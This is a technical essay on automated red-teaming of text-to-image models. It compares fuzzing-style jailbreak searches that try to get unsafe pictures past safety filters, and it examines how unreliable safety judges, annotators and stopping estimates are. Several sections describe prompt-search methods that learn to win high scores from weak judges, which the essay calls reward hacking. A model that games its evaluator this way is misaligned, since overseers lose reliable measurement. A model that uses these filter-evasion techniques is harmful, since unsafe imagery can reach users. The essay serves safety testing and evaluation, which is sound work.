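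It may be more useful to record where a request stops. Chen and colleagues note that the planner and the individual tools may have separate safeguards, often with nothing checking the whole series of steps. OrchJail records only whether the agent refused, but a developer testing its own agent could also record which safeguard blocked the request. A request that passes the planner and stops at the third tool would then count as progress over one that the planner rejects, much as AFL can keep a partly correct input when a program checks each byte separately.

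In tests on three agents with 100 target prompts, OrchJail solved between 66.27% and 91.68% of the targets, about nine or ten percentage points more than JailFuzzer on each agent. It also needed one to two fewer queries on average.

These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. As written, the formula for success compares the picture with the rewritten prompt instead of the original target, so a harmless rewrite with a matching picture could count as a success. In a separate table of how natural the prompts read, nine of the fifteen values also appear in Dong and colleagues' paper, where they belong to other models or methods. The paper reporting these results doesn't explain the overlap.

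### The price of variety

Suppose a tester can generate 3,000 pictures and knows one weakness that produces an unsafe picture on 60% of tries. Exploring elsewhere produces an unsafe picture on only 1% of tries, but each one is a new kind of fault.

| Share of pictures spent exploring | Unsafe pictures | Kinds of fault known at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,623 | 4 |
| 50% | 915 | 16 |
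| All | 30 | 31 |

Researchers who compare methods by attack success rate are in effect choosing the first row. A developer who wants to know what is wrong with a model would probably choose another row, although the 1,800 pictures could help train a filter against that one weakness.

The best choice depends on how often each method finds new faults, which nobody has measured. If exploring finds a new fault only once in 10,000 tries, a search that rewards novelty will probably use its whole budget on varied but harmless prompts. Faults may also cluster, so that small changes to a successful prompt reveal new kinds of fault more often than exploring does. Following success would then find both more unsafe prompts and more kinds of fault, at least until the cluster runs out.

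*DiveR-CT* (2024), which concerns language models, argues that always maximizing the unsafe score reduces variety. Its method relaxes that goal so that rewards for novelty can have more influence. This seems sensible for images too, because a clearly unsafe picture is no more useful a finding at a score of 0.95 than at 0.90.

The GenBreak experiments suggest that a search can sometimes gain variety with little loss of harmfulness. Wang and colleagues compared plain reinforcement learning with Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards. With the rewards, the average harm score was lower for nudity (0.757 against 0.842) and violence (0.880 against 0.986). For hate, it was much higher (0.583 against 0.145), because plain reinforcement learning had settled on near-identical prompts that weren't effective. Novelty rewards can evidently get a search out of such a dead end, but this result comes from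 training a model, and mutating a corpus may work differently.

A search that follows success also depends on early success. When none of FLIRT's starting examples produced an unsafe picture, it still succeeded more than 40% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with either of its two scoring rules. With two unsafe examples, it exceeded 90% using the plain scoring rule. A tester may have no such examples for a well-guarded system.

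*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* provides further evidence that remembering successes raises the success rate. Its search keeps a list of its most harmful prompts and compares its two latest attempts. In a test on sexual content with a safety-trained model, removing this guidance cut the success rate from 37.67% to 21.83%, which was lower than the 27.33% reached with all feedback removed.

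The same paper tested FLIRT and ART for 20 rounds each on two newer models. According to one judge, FLIRT, with its scoring changed to favour harmless-looking prompts, succeeded 50.06% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 49.34% on FLUX, while ART reached 45.08% and 43.82%. But when a success had to be confirmed by a majority of three people, FLIRT scored 5.0% on FLUX and ART 5.5%, so following success no longer gave an advantage there.

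None of these experiments directly compares a search guided by success with one guided by newness. The comparison in *ART* comes closest. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.27% of ordinary captions gave at least one flagged picture out of five, compared with 44.31% of prompts from Hong and colleagues' method and 56.25% of ART's. But nobody mutated the captions, and the comparison does not account for the other two methods' training.

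In one version of OrchJail, Chen and colleagues picked one of the rewritten prompts at random instead of scoring them. This version needed the most queries of any they tried. Its rewrites still drew on past successes, so it wasn't a random search.

No published experiment seems to have compared random, success-guided and newness-guided mutation on a text-to-image model using the same starting prompts and the same number of pictures. A fair comparison would also need to count any pictures used for training toward that number. It couldn't rely on success rate alone, because FLIRT's 39 repeated prompts would beat a search that had found hundreds.

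## Unsafe according to a classifier

When a program crashes, the operating system stops it and reports an error, so a fuzzer can detect crashes reliably, even though it may count one bug hundreds of times. An image model returns unsafe pictures in the same way as safe ones. The fuzzer therefore needs a classifier to tell them apart, and the classifier can only estimate whether a picture is unsafe.

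Calling a prompt unsafe involves three separate claims: that a picture breaks a stated rule, that the classifier flags it, and that the prompt produces such pictures at a certain rate. Suppose the rule forbids visible wounds, and 2% of the pictures from a prompt for a battlefield painting show them. A classifier that reacts to the colour red might flag 20% of the pictures, none of which show wounds. A paper could then report a success rate of 20% when the true rate was 2%.

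### People disagree about the pictures too

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find that researchers who attack language models seldom write down what counts as a success. They reread ten prompts about politics from an earlier study, which had counted any answer as a breach of company policy and reported success rates above 80%. They judged that answering one of the prompts would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless.

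Annotators can still disagree when they follow a written rule. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two people each call half the pictures unsafe at random, they will agree on about 50% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) had eight people label 1,500 pictures from five open models, with at least four votes per picture. Agreement between the labelers (kappa) was 0.85 for violence and for sexual content and 0.80 for self-harm, but 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. Kappa was much lower in the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues that introduced RISE, at 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate.

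The choice of pictures probably explains much of this gap. The eight annotators scored every picture for all five harms, so most of their scores were for harms the prompt hadn't asked for, which were easy to agree on. The RISE pictures came from attempts to get past filters, and the nudity set deliberately included many that a judge had scored highly. A fuzzer's findings will look more like the RISE pictures, so a tester should expect the lower agreement.

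All eight annotators in the first study were Greek. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women's harm scores for generated images differed significantly from men's and were higher on average. Its annotators agreed more about whether a picture might harm other people than about whether it harmed them personally, so agreement also depends on how the question is worded.

A tester must then decide how many people have to agree. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* had three annotators check 220 prompts from its own search on FLUX, each with one picture. A prompt succeeded if it looked harmless but produced a harmful picture. The success rate was 2% if all three annotators had to agree, 11% for a majority and 37% if one was enough. With three automatic judges, the same method had success rates of 58.7%, 49.6% and 1.2%. These rates count a prompt as successful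 if any of three pictures was flagged, which makes success easier, but the differences between them come entirely from the choice of judge.

### When most flagged pictures are harmless

Suppose 1% of a model's pictures are unsafe. The judge has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the unsafe pictures, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it also flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 pictures:

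| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged pictures are unsafe, so the judge's precision is about 15%. Precision depends on how common unsafe pictures are. If 30% of the pictures were unsafe, the same judge would have a precision of 89%. A precision measured on a collection with many unsafe pictures is therefore a poor estimate of the judge's precision in a search where they are rare.

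A classifier's rate of agreement with people can mislead in the same way. Leng and colleagues chose their classifier by comparing three candidates with human labels on 400 pictures. The candidates matched the labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. That was a sensible way to choose, but if only 1% of pictures were unsafe, a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with people 99% of the time.

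Let α be the true share of unsafe pictures, r the judge's recall and a its false-alarm rate. The share it flags is then

f = rα + a(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe systems look different. In their example, half of each system's outputs are unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it flags 60% of the first system's outputs and 46% of the second's. Solving for r and a gives 0.90 and 0.30 for the first system and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second.

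Something similar seems to have happened with real image models. On prompts for gore, the annotators in the Greek study found violence in 98% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 74% of those from SDXL, an older model, based on 50 pictures from each. OpenAI's moderation tool, run on the full set of pictures, flagged 33.2% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 57.6% from SDXL. A tester who relied on that tool would have wrongly concluded that Stable Diffusion 3.5 was safer. Amazon's Rekognition flagged 76.6% and 56.3%, which ranks the models in the same order as the annotators did.

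Comparisons within one family of models may be more robust. When Friedrich and colleagues re-scored their pictures with four classifiers, the rates differed about twofold, from 9.2% to 19.3% for one version of the model, but all four classifiers ranked the main versions in the same order. Those versions differed only in their training pictures, so each classifier probably made similar mistakes on all of them. A classifier's mistakes may vary more between two fuzzers that produce very different pictures from the same model.

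### How many pictures a rare fault takes

If a prompt gives an unsafe picture 2% of the time, the chance of getting at least one unsafe picture in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 149. At six seconds a picture, that takes about 15 minutes per prompt, and a budget of 3,000 pictures would cover only 20 prompts. Kaur (2026) does the same calculation for a 1% failure rate in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and gets 299 trials.

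These figures are for a classifier that makes no mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe pictures, a completely harmless prompt has a 99.95% chance of at least one flag in 149 pictures. The tester could instead compare the share of pictures flagged, which would be 6.7% for the unsafe prompt and 5% for the harmless one, but telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 pictures per prompt.

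Having a person look at the flagged pictures takes much less work. The judge will flag about ten of the 149 pictures from the unsafe prompt, and there is a 93% chance that at least one flagged picture is really unsafe.

Testers comparing methods also need to give each one the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two attacks on the language model Llama 2, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They then sent each unaltered request from another study 50 times to a Llama 2 model set to give highly random answers. This succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks in that study, though the judges weren't identical.

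### Checking the usual judges against people

The RISE study, from September 2026, gives the most detailed evidence on how these problems affect image models. Kharlapenko and colleagues had annotators from their own team label about 1,300 pictures from several commercial systems as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as unsafe.

The team then wrote strict criteria for each type of harm and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can examine pictures, use them to score each picture from 0 to 1. They revised the criteria when early searches found loopholes, froze them before the main comparisons, and set the threshold for a flag at 0.7. The table compares how well this calibrated judge and three judges from earlier work (NudeNet, Q16 and the vision-language model InternVL2) detect nudity. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

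| Image model | Unsafe / labelled pictures | Calibrated judge | NudeNet | Q16 | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 / 189 | 67%, 70% | 67%, 8% | 27%, 57% | 35%, 79% |
| Nano Banana Pro 1 | 26 / 164 | 51%, 73% | 60%, 12% | 16%, 81% | 19%, 88% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 / 87 | 56%, 91% | 17%, 5% | 22%, 9% | 29%, 95% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 / 64 | 68%, 71% | 71%, 24% | 80%, 19% | 33%, 95% |

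NudeNet misses most of the unsafe pictures. The paper's text gives its recall as 4–8%, but the table has it as high as 24%. InternVL2 flags too many pictures. It flagged about 72 of the 87 pictures from Nano Banana 2, of which 21 were unsafe. The samples are small, and NudeNet's 5% recall on Nano Banana 2 is one picture out of 22.

The calibrated judge is better overall, but between a third and a half of its flags are still wrong. For four other harms on DALL·E 3, it had 49% precision and 69% recall on 433 pictures, 88 of them unsafe. Its measured recall for nudity may also be too high, because the team chose the pictures partly by Gemini's score and took extra high-scoring ones. Unsafe pictures that Gemini had scored low were therefore less likely to be included.

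A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more unsafe pictures. On 582 pictures with sexual content as the target, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. For the pictures from DALL·E 3 alone, precision reached 100% and recall fell to 9%, so a threshold that suits one image model can miss most of the unsafe pictures from another.

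The Greek study found a similar problem with OpenAI's moderation tool. At the usual threshold, the tool caught 30.4% of the sexual pictures and 14.9% of those showing self-harm, although it scored unsafe pictures above safe ones more than 90% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of the unsafe pictures. The tool has no category for stereotypes, so the researchers used its highest score for any harm. That score ranked pictures no better than chance, so no threshold would help, and a fuzzer that used it to search for stereotypes would get no useful information.

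### High scores from the wrong judge

Kharlapenko and colleagues next ran three methods that train a language model to write prompts: curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong and colleagues' method, which rewards new prompts) and two methods from 2025, FGPI and RPG-RT. They first used each method's usual kind of judge, then re-scored the same results.

| Method | Tested on | Success by its own judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
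|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | FLUX.2, lenient filter | 100% | 0% of pictures |
| FGPI | FLUX.2, lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 pictures from 990 requests (0.3%) |

The last row exaggerates the fall because it switches from counting prompts to counting pictures. Each of the 33 prompts had 30 requests, and the three pictures came from at most three prompts, or 9%. A fall from 52% to 9% or less is still very large. The curiosity-driven figures don't include counts.

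These methods had learned to get high scores from their judges, which researchers call reward hacking. The same thing can happen without training, because any search that keeps high-scoring prompts also keeps those the judge scores too highly. Mutating a false alarm is then likely to produce more false alarms.

Training with the calibrated judge instead of the weak one raised the share of flagged pictures from 0% to 13.0% for the curiosity-driven method, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI, and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. The better judge therefore improved the search as well as the measurement. FGPI's language model reached 2.5% without any training, so training it with the weak judge had added almost nothing.

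### What happened under a stricter filter

The filter on FLUX.2 was OpenAI's moderation tool, which blocked prompts and pictures whose score for sexual content exceeded a threshold. Kharlapenko and colleagues lowered this threshold from 0.85 to 0.05 without changing the image model. The share of flagged pictures fell to 0% for both FGPI and the curiosity-driven method, even with the calibrated judge. Training under the strict filter from the start also gave 0%.

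The reason seems to be that FGPI had few successes to learn from. Collecting its training examples produced 51 flagged pictures from 1,444 requests under the lenient filter, but only three from 1,550 under the strict one.

Part of the drop may also be due to the strict filter blocking unsafe pictures. But some could still get through, since RISE, the team's own method, got flagged pictures from about 4.75% of its prompts under the same filter, averaged over three runs.

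RPG-RT held up slightly better on DALL·E 3, apparently because of its seed prompts. In a run of about 5,000 requests, the prompts it derived from the same seed prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for RISE. It also produced 5.8 different word pairs per attempt, compared with 17.9 for RISE. With simpler seed prompts, it had no successes according to the calibrated judge. The similarity figures are a little unfair to RPG-RT because they ignore the variety between seed prompts, and RPG-RT had 33 seed prompts while RISE had three short scene descriptions. But they suggest that RPG-RT was mostly recombining material that people had written.

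Five other methods did no better. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt succeeded on 92–100% of prompts when tested on older models with their own measures of success, close to their published results. On DALL·E 3, human reviewers confirmed no successes for any of the three. *ART* had no successes on FLUX.2 under the strict filter, and GhostPrompt had none on DALL·E 3 according to the calibrated judge.

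### RISE's own results

RISE searches for general instructions on how to write prompts, rather than for individual prompts. A language model turns each instruction into several prompts, and the image model generates three pictures from each prompt. An instruction's score is the average score of its three best prompts, so one rare success isn't lost among many failures. Sixteen groups of instructions evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange members. The search favours parents that score above their group's median and haven't been used often. In a second stage, it reuses the five best instructions unchanged.

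A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its three pictures does:

| Image model | Stage | Requests | Prompts flagged by the judge | Prompts confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 2,500 | 11.84% | 5.16% |
| | Reuse | 1,500 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 2,500 | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| | Reuse | 1,500 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2,500 | 2.32% | 1.52% |
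| | Reuse | 1,500 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The denominator is the number of prompts, which is at most a third of the number of requests. All these figures are for nudity.

On DALL·E 3, people confirmed 44% of the prompts flagged in the search and 55% of those flagged in the second stage. The judge's precision on that model was 67% on one set of labelled pictures and 59% on a slightly different one, so the search may have found some kinds of pictures that the judge wrongly flags. On the other two models, the confirmed share was close to the measured precision. People apparently checked only what the judge had flagged, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

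For other harms, the team mostly multiplied the share of prompts flagged by the judge's precision. On Nano Banana 2, this lowered the rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%. The adjustment is rough because it applies a precision measured on single pictures to prompts with three pictures each, and it doesn't add anything the judge missed.

In a smaller test on FLUX.2, 3.67% of prompts produced flagged pictures when the search evolved instructions, compared with 0.9% when it was applied directly to prompts. Evolving instructions also produced about twice as many different word pairs. These results are promising for the design of prompt fuzzers, but they come from single runs, and the success rates are based on the judge's classifications.

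The study has other limits. The annotators belonged to the team that was testing its own method, and they had little guidance and no detailed examples. The comparison between methods covers only nudity. FGPI had no public code, so the team rebuilt it from its description. They tested their version on FLUX.2, whereas the 85.71% originally reported for FGPI was on DALL·E 3. For RPG-RT, they had the code but not the ten prompts used in the original evaluation. These problems could explain some of the near-zero results, but probably not the gap between two judges on the same pictures.

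### Does rewarding newness make the errors worse?

Developers test judges mostly on familiar pictures, while a fuzzer that rewards novelty searches for unusual ones. If a judge makes more mistakes on unusual pictures, the fuzzer will steer towards those mistakes. Suppose 1% of the pictures in each group are unsafe and the judge catches 90% of them. If its false-alarm rate is 2% on familiar pictures and 10% on unusual ones, its precision is 31% on the familiar pictures and 8% on the unusual ones.

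This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have compared a judge's error rates on pictures from a novelty-guided search and pictures from a random search.

The best-known related case is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures that an image classifier would assign to each of its categories with high confidence. With a classifier for handwritten digits, half the pictures scored at least 99.99% after 200 generations, but people couldn't recognise any digits in them. With a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object, the search also produced many unrecognisable pictures with scores above 99%.

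MAP-Elites rewards variety, but evolving pictures for one category at a time gave the same result, so the cause was the pressure to raise the classifier's score, not the search for something new. The search could change pictures directly, pixel by pixel or through mathematical patterns, whereas a prompt fuzzer can use only pictures that an image model will produce. This limit should make a judge harder to fool, though the methods in the RISE study still fooled one.

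Classifiers don't always make more errors on unfamiliar pictures. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared classifiers on real and AI-generated pictures using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 on real pictures to 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet also did worse. Three other classifiers did better on the generated pictures, including one trained only on unsafe pictures from image models. Accuracy probably depends on how far a picture is from the classifier's own training data, a distance that a fuzzer's newness signal doesn't measure.

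The re-test of the curiosity-driven method gives the argument little support. The method rewards new prompts, and its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the other two methods failed in much the same way. With a better, calibrated judge, the curiosity-driven method had the highest success rate of the three, so rewarding new prompts evidently didn't prevent it from learning to produce pictures that this judge would flag.

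The harm from the judge's errors depends on how the search uses the judge. Under the distance rule, the judge doesn't affect which prompts the fuzzer keeps, so a false alarm only adds a wrong entry to the list of findings. In a search that builds on prompts the judge marks as successful, the same false alarm can become the parent of hundreds of prompts. MAP-Elites may have both problems, because in a cell with no unsafe pictures it keeps the harmless picture that the judge scores highest.

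Newness could still distort the final count more, because 30 very different false alarms look like 30 kinds of fault, while one false alarm repeated 500 times adds only one. To settle the question, a tester could run a newness-guided search and a random one on the same model, then have people label random samples from both without knowing which search produced each picture. The samples would need to include unflagged pictures to measure what the judge misses.

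### Making the verdict more reliable

Written criteria are a good place to start. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a judge that takes a policy as part of its input and can classify nude art as adult content under one policy and as normal under another. With written policies, two testers who disagree about nude art can at least see that they are using different rules. Testers also need to revise their criteria when a search finds a loophole, as the RISE team did, but any change after the comparison has begun makes earlier and later results hard to compare. Like categories, criteria can have gaps. When asked why a generated image might be harmful, the raters in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) gave 1,723 answers that were not on the study's list.

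Human review removes most of the false alarms. In the example with 10,000 pictures, checking the 585 flagged ones at 30 seconds each takes just under five hours. This review can't recover the ten unsafe pictures that the judge missed, and a random sample of 300 unflagged pictures has only a 28% chance of containing any of them. Checking pictures that scored just below the threshold may be a better use of the time than sampling at random.

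Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a picture counts only if two judges flag it, each with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 unsafe pictures and about 25 safe ones, which raises precision from 15% to 77%. But if the judges share half of their false alarms, both will flag about 248 safe pictures instead of 25, and precision will be only 25%.

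Judges often share mistakes because many have similar training data. To check that its criteria didn't depend on Gemini, RISE compared Gemini with six other models on the 582 labelled pictures, and they agreed with Gemini on 75–84% of them. One of the six was another version of Gemini. Some models can't serve as judges at all. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to score about two in five of the pictures.

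Work on language models suggests that using several judges can also make a search harder to fool. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a separate yes-or-no question for each goal of an attack and averaged the answer with a general moderation score, so an attack couldn't get the full score by producing something vaguely offensive but unrelated to its goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found no significant reward hacking when it used varied judges with detailed instructions, but found more in early experiments that rewarded a model using a single detector. Those experiments also differed in other ways, so the varied judges may not be the only reason for the difference.

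If a tester only needs the overall rate of unsafe pictures, a formula can correct for a judge's known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring recall and false alarms on pictures or texts that people have also labelled. Solving the earlier equation for α then gives the version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

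α = (f − a)/(r − a).

In the first example, the judge flagged 5.85% of the pictures, and (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct 1%. But the formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when unsafe pictures are rare. If the search produces unusual pictures on which the judge's false-alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the judge will flag 6.84%, and the formula will give 2.2%. If the false-alarm rate is 4%, the formula will give a negative number.

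*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such errors grow as r − a shrinks. With r − a = 0.2, a mistake of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would shift the estimate by about five points. The paper also warns against using one set of labelled examples to correct the results for several models, which can reverse a comparison between them. The same caution should apply to two fuzzers that produce different kinds of picture, so each needs its own labelled sample of the pictures it generated.

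## What it means when a search stops finding anything new

Even a perfect judge can assess only the pictures a search has already made. A tester who wants to stop, or to report how safe a model is, also has to estimate what the search would find with more time. Software testers use coverage to make this estimate as well as to guide the search. A fuzzer that is still reaching new code every minute has probably left a lot untested.

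### Counting what has turned up once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but the catch gives some information about the missing ones. If many species appear only once in the catch, the ecologist has probably missed many more. If every species in the catch has appeared dozens of times, the next insect will almost certainly belong to one already caught.

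In software, each test input corresponds to an insect. Its species can be any discrete property of the run, such as the path through the program or the line where it crashed. An input can also belong to many species at once if each branch it covers counts as a species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet seen.

For images, the species could be cells. Suppose a tester sorts 5,000 independent pictures into cells, and 40 cells contain exactly one picture. The last picture the model made fell in a new cell only if no other picture shares that cell, which is true of 40 pictures. Any of the 5,000 was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one fell in a new cell is about 40/5,000, or 0.8%. The chance for the next picture is nearly the same.

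The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a test belongs to species i. After n tests, species i is still missing with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the average chance that the next test finds something new is

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

In n + 1 tests, species i turns up exactly once with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, because its one appearance can fall in any of n + 1 places. Adding this up over all species gives the expected number of singletons, meaning species seen once, and it equals (n + 1) × U(n). *Forking* (2026), a paper about overfitting, uses the same identity. For large n the extra test hardly matters, so the estimate is

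U ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of singletons. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good published in 1953. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches it as a way to decide when to end a fuzzing campaign.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, which gives a discovery probability of 7 in a million, or a new path about every 96 seconds. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had occurred once, and the expected wait was 15 minutes. AFL's display would have misled a tester, because the time since the last new path fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, even though discovery had slowed. That time depends on a single input, while f₁, the number of paths that have occurred once,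 is counted over the whole run.

### The same pictures in smaller cells

If the tester divides the same 5,000 pictures more finely, 2,000 cells might contain one picture each, and the estimate rises from 0.8% to 40%. Both figures can be correct, because 0.8% is the chance of a new kind of scene, while 40% might be the chance of a new combination of scene, lighting and clothing. Readers can therefore interpret "the search has a 0.8% chance of finding anything new" only if the tester also describes the cells.

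Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on real data. They sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 14 states by activity, then 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, then 78 by adding how vigorous the movement was. Finer divisions put a larger share of the recordings in states with little data. With a still finer division, 95% of another set of motion recordings fell in states with fewer than five examples, as did 95% of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence that machine-learning systems in general have such gaps. But different states would have given different percentages, so the match may be a coincidence.

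A tester can still compare two searches, or one search at two times, by choosing the division in advance and using it for both. For safety, counting kinds of unsafe picture may be most useful. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 pictures are unsafe, and people sort these into 12 kinds, six of which occur once. The chance that the next picture shows a new kind is about 6/5,000, or 0.12%, so finding one would take about 830 more pictures. People still have to decide what makes two unsafe pictures the same kind, but they need to sort only 50.

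Objects and relations from captions need a correction, because one picture can contain several new ones. Suppose 300 triples occur only once, and all of them come from 60 of the 5,000 pictures. Dividing 300 by 5,000 gives 0.06, the expected number of new triples in the next picture. The chance that the next picture contains any new triple is lower. To estimate it, Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count the tests that contain at least one singleton, an item seen only once. Here that gives 60/5,000, or 1.2%. They tried this on FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, with AFL++'s coverage guidance switched off. After 24 hours, 425 blocks of code had each been run by only one input, and 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When the researchers ran as many inputs again, 58 of the new inputs reached code that the first batch had missed.

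Even with a fixed division, an estimate from 5,000 pictures is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee, valid for any distribution, that with 95% confidence the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80/n). For 5,000 pictures that is 7.2 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.8% guarantees only that the true figure is below 8%. Böhme cites a result that puts the typical error below 1/√n, or 1.4 points, which is a much smaller limit but still larger than the estimate itself.

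### What 5,000 safe pictures show

A tester can avoid cells altogether by asking only how often pictures are unsafe. If the true rate is p, then 5,000 independent pictures are all safe with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.06%.

If the rate were above 0.06%, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, so 0.06% is an upper bound with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula to calculate a bound of 10% from 29 clean trials and 0.1% from 2,995. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of the bound.

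The bound applies only to prompts from the same source and to unsafe pictures the judge can recognise. If the judge detects 70% of unsafe pictures, the bound rises to 0.086%. If it detects 8%, as NudeNet did on one set of pictures from DALL·E 3, the bound rises to 0.75%.

Böhme's model can handle random noise by treating it as part of the input, so that each test is a prompt together with a noise pattern. But the tests must be independent, and ten pictures of one prompt usually have a lot in common. If a tester makes ten pictures for each of 500 prompts, the 5,000 pictures may provide little more evidence than 500 independent tests, which would give a bound of 0.6%. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, adds that results must not depend on earlier tests. An image service that tightens its filter after several refusals would break this condition.

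A bound of 0.06% also allows for many failures. Even if the prompts were a random sample of what people ask for, the 4 billion pictures people make each week with OpenAI's tools could still include up to 2.4 million failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million pictures without a failure, which would take 208 days at six seconds each.

Kaur looks at how well a clean result can distinguish a model from one that fails half as often. For a fixed number of prompts, this gets harder as the harm gets rarer. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

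In principle, the discovery probability is also an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next test exposes a fault when none has so far. Böhme argues this by making the verdict part of the species, so that "beach, safe" and "beach, unsafe" count separately. If the search has found nothing unsafe, every unsafe species is still undiscovered, so the chance that the next test finds one can't exceed the discovery probability.

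The estimate of the discovery probability may be too low. If a tester sorts 5,000 safe pictures into two broad cells, each cell will hold thousands, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, although the true unsafe rate could easily be 0.03%. Good-Turing is right on average over many runs, but those include runs that produced exactly one unsafe picture, and a tester who found none knows that their run wasn't one of them. Lee and Böhme avoid a zero estimate by always counting at least one singleton, but here that gives 0.02%, which is still below 0.03%. A tester who has found nothing unsafe should report the 0.06% bound instead.

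In software, the estimate is usually too high because most newly reached code contains no bug. For four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, even Lee and Böhme's improved estimate averaged roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a new bug.

### When the search learns from its results

These calculations assume that the chance of reaching each species stays the same. A blackbox fuzzer that always mutates the same inputs meets this condition, but a fuzzer that adds its discoveries to the corpus doesn't. In the four-byte example, each mutation changes one byte, so the chance that the next try crashes the program is zero until the corpus contains an input with three correct bytes, when it jumps to 1 in 4,096. A tester couldn't have predicted that jump from how often earlier inputs had crashed the program.

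Researchers call this adaptive bias, and it appears in Böhme's week-long AFL run. Just before six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000, but then AFL suddenly found many more. Böhme also estimated how many paths remained to be found, using f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 12 hours this gives about 1,430, about three times the roughly 450 that AFL found in the rest of the week. At 24 hours it gives 107, about a third of the roughly 300 that AFL went on to find.

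Böhme expected the bias to fade as discoveries became rare and the corpus stopped changing. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. A tester who relies on these estimates may have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to actually reach the estimated level of risk.

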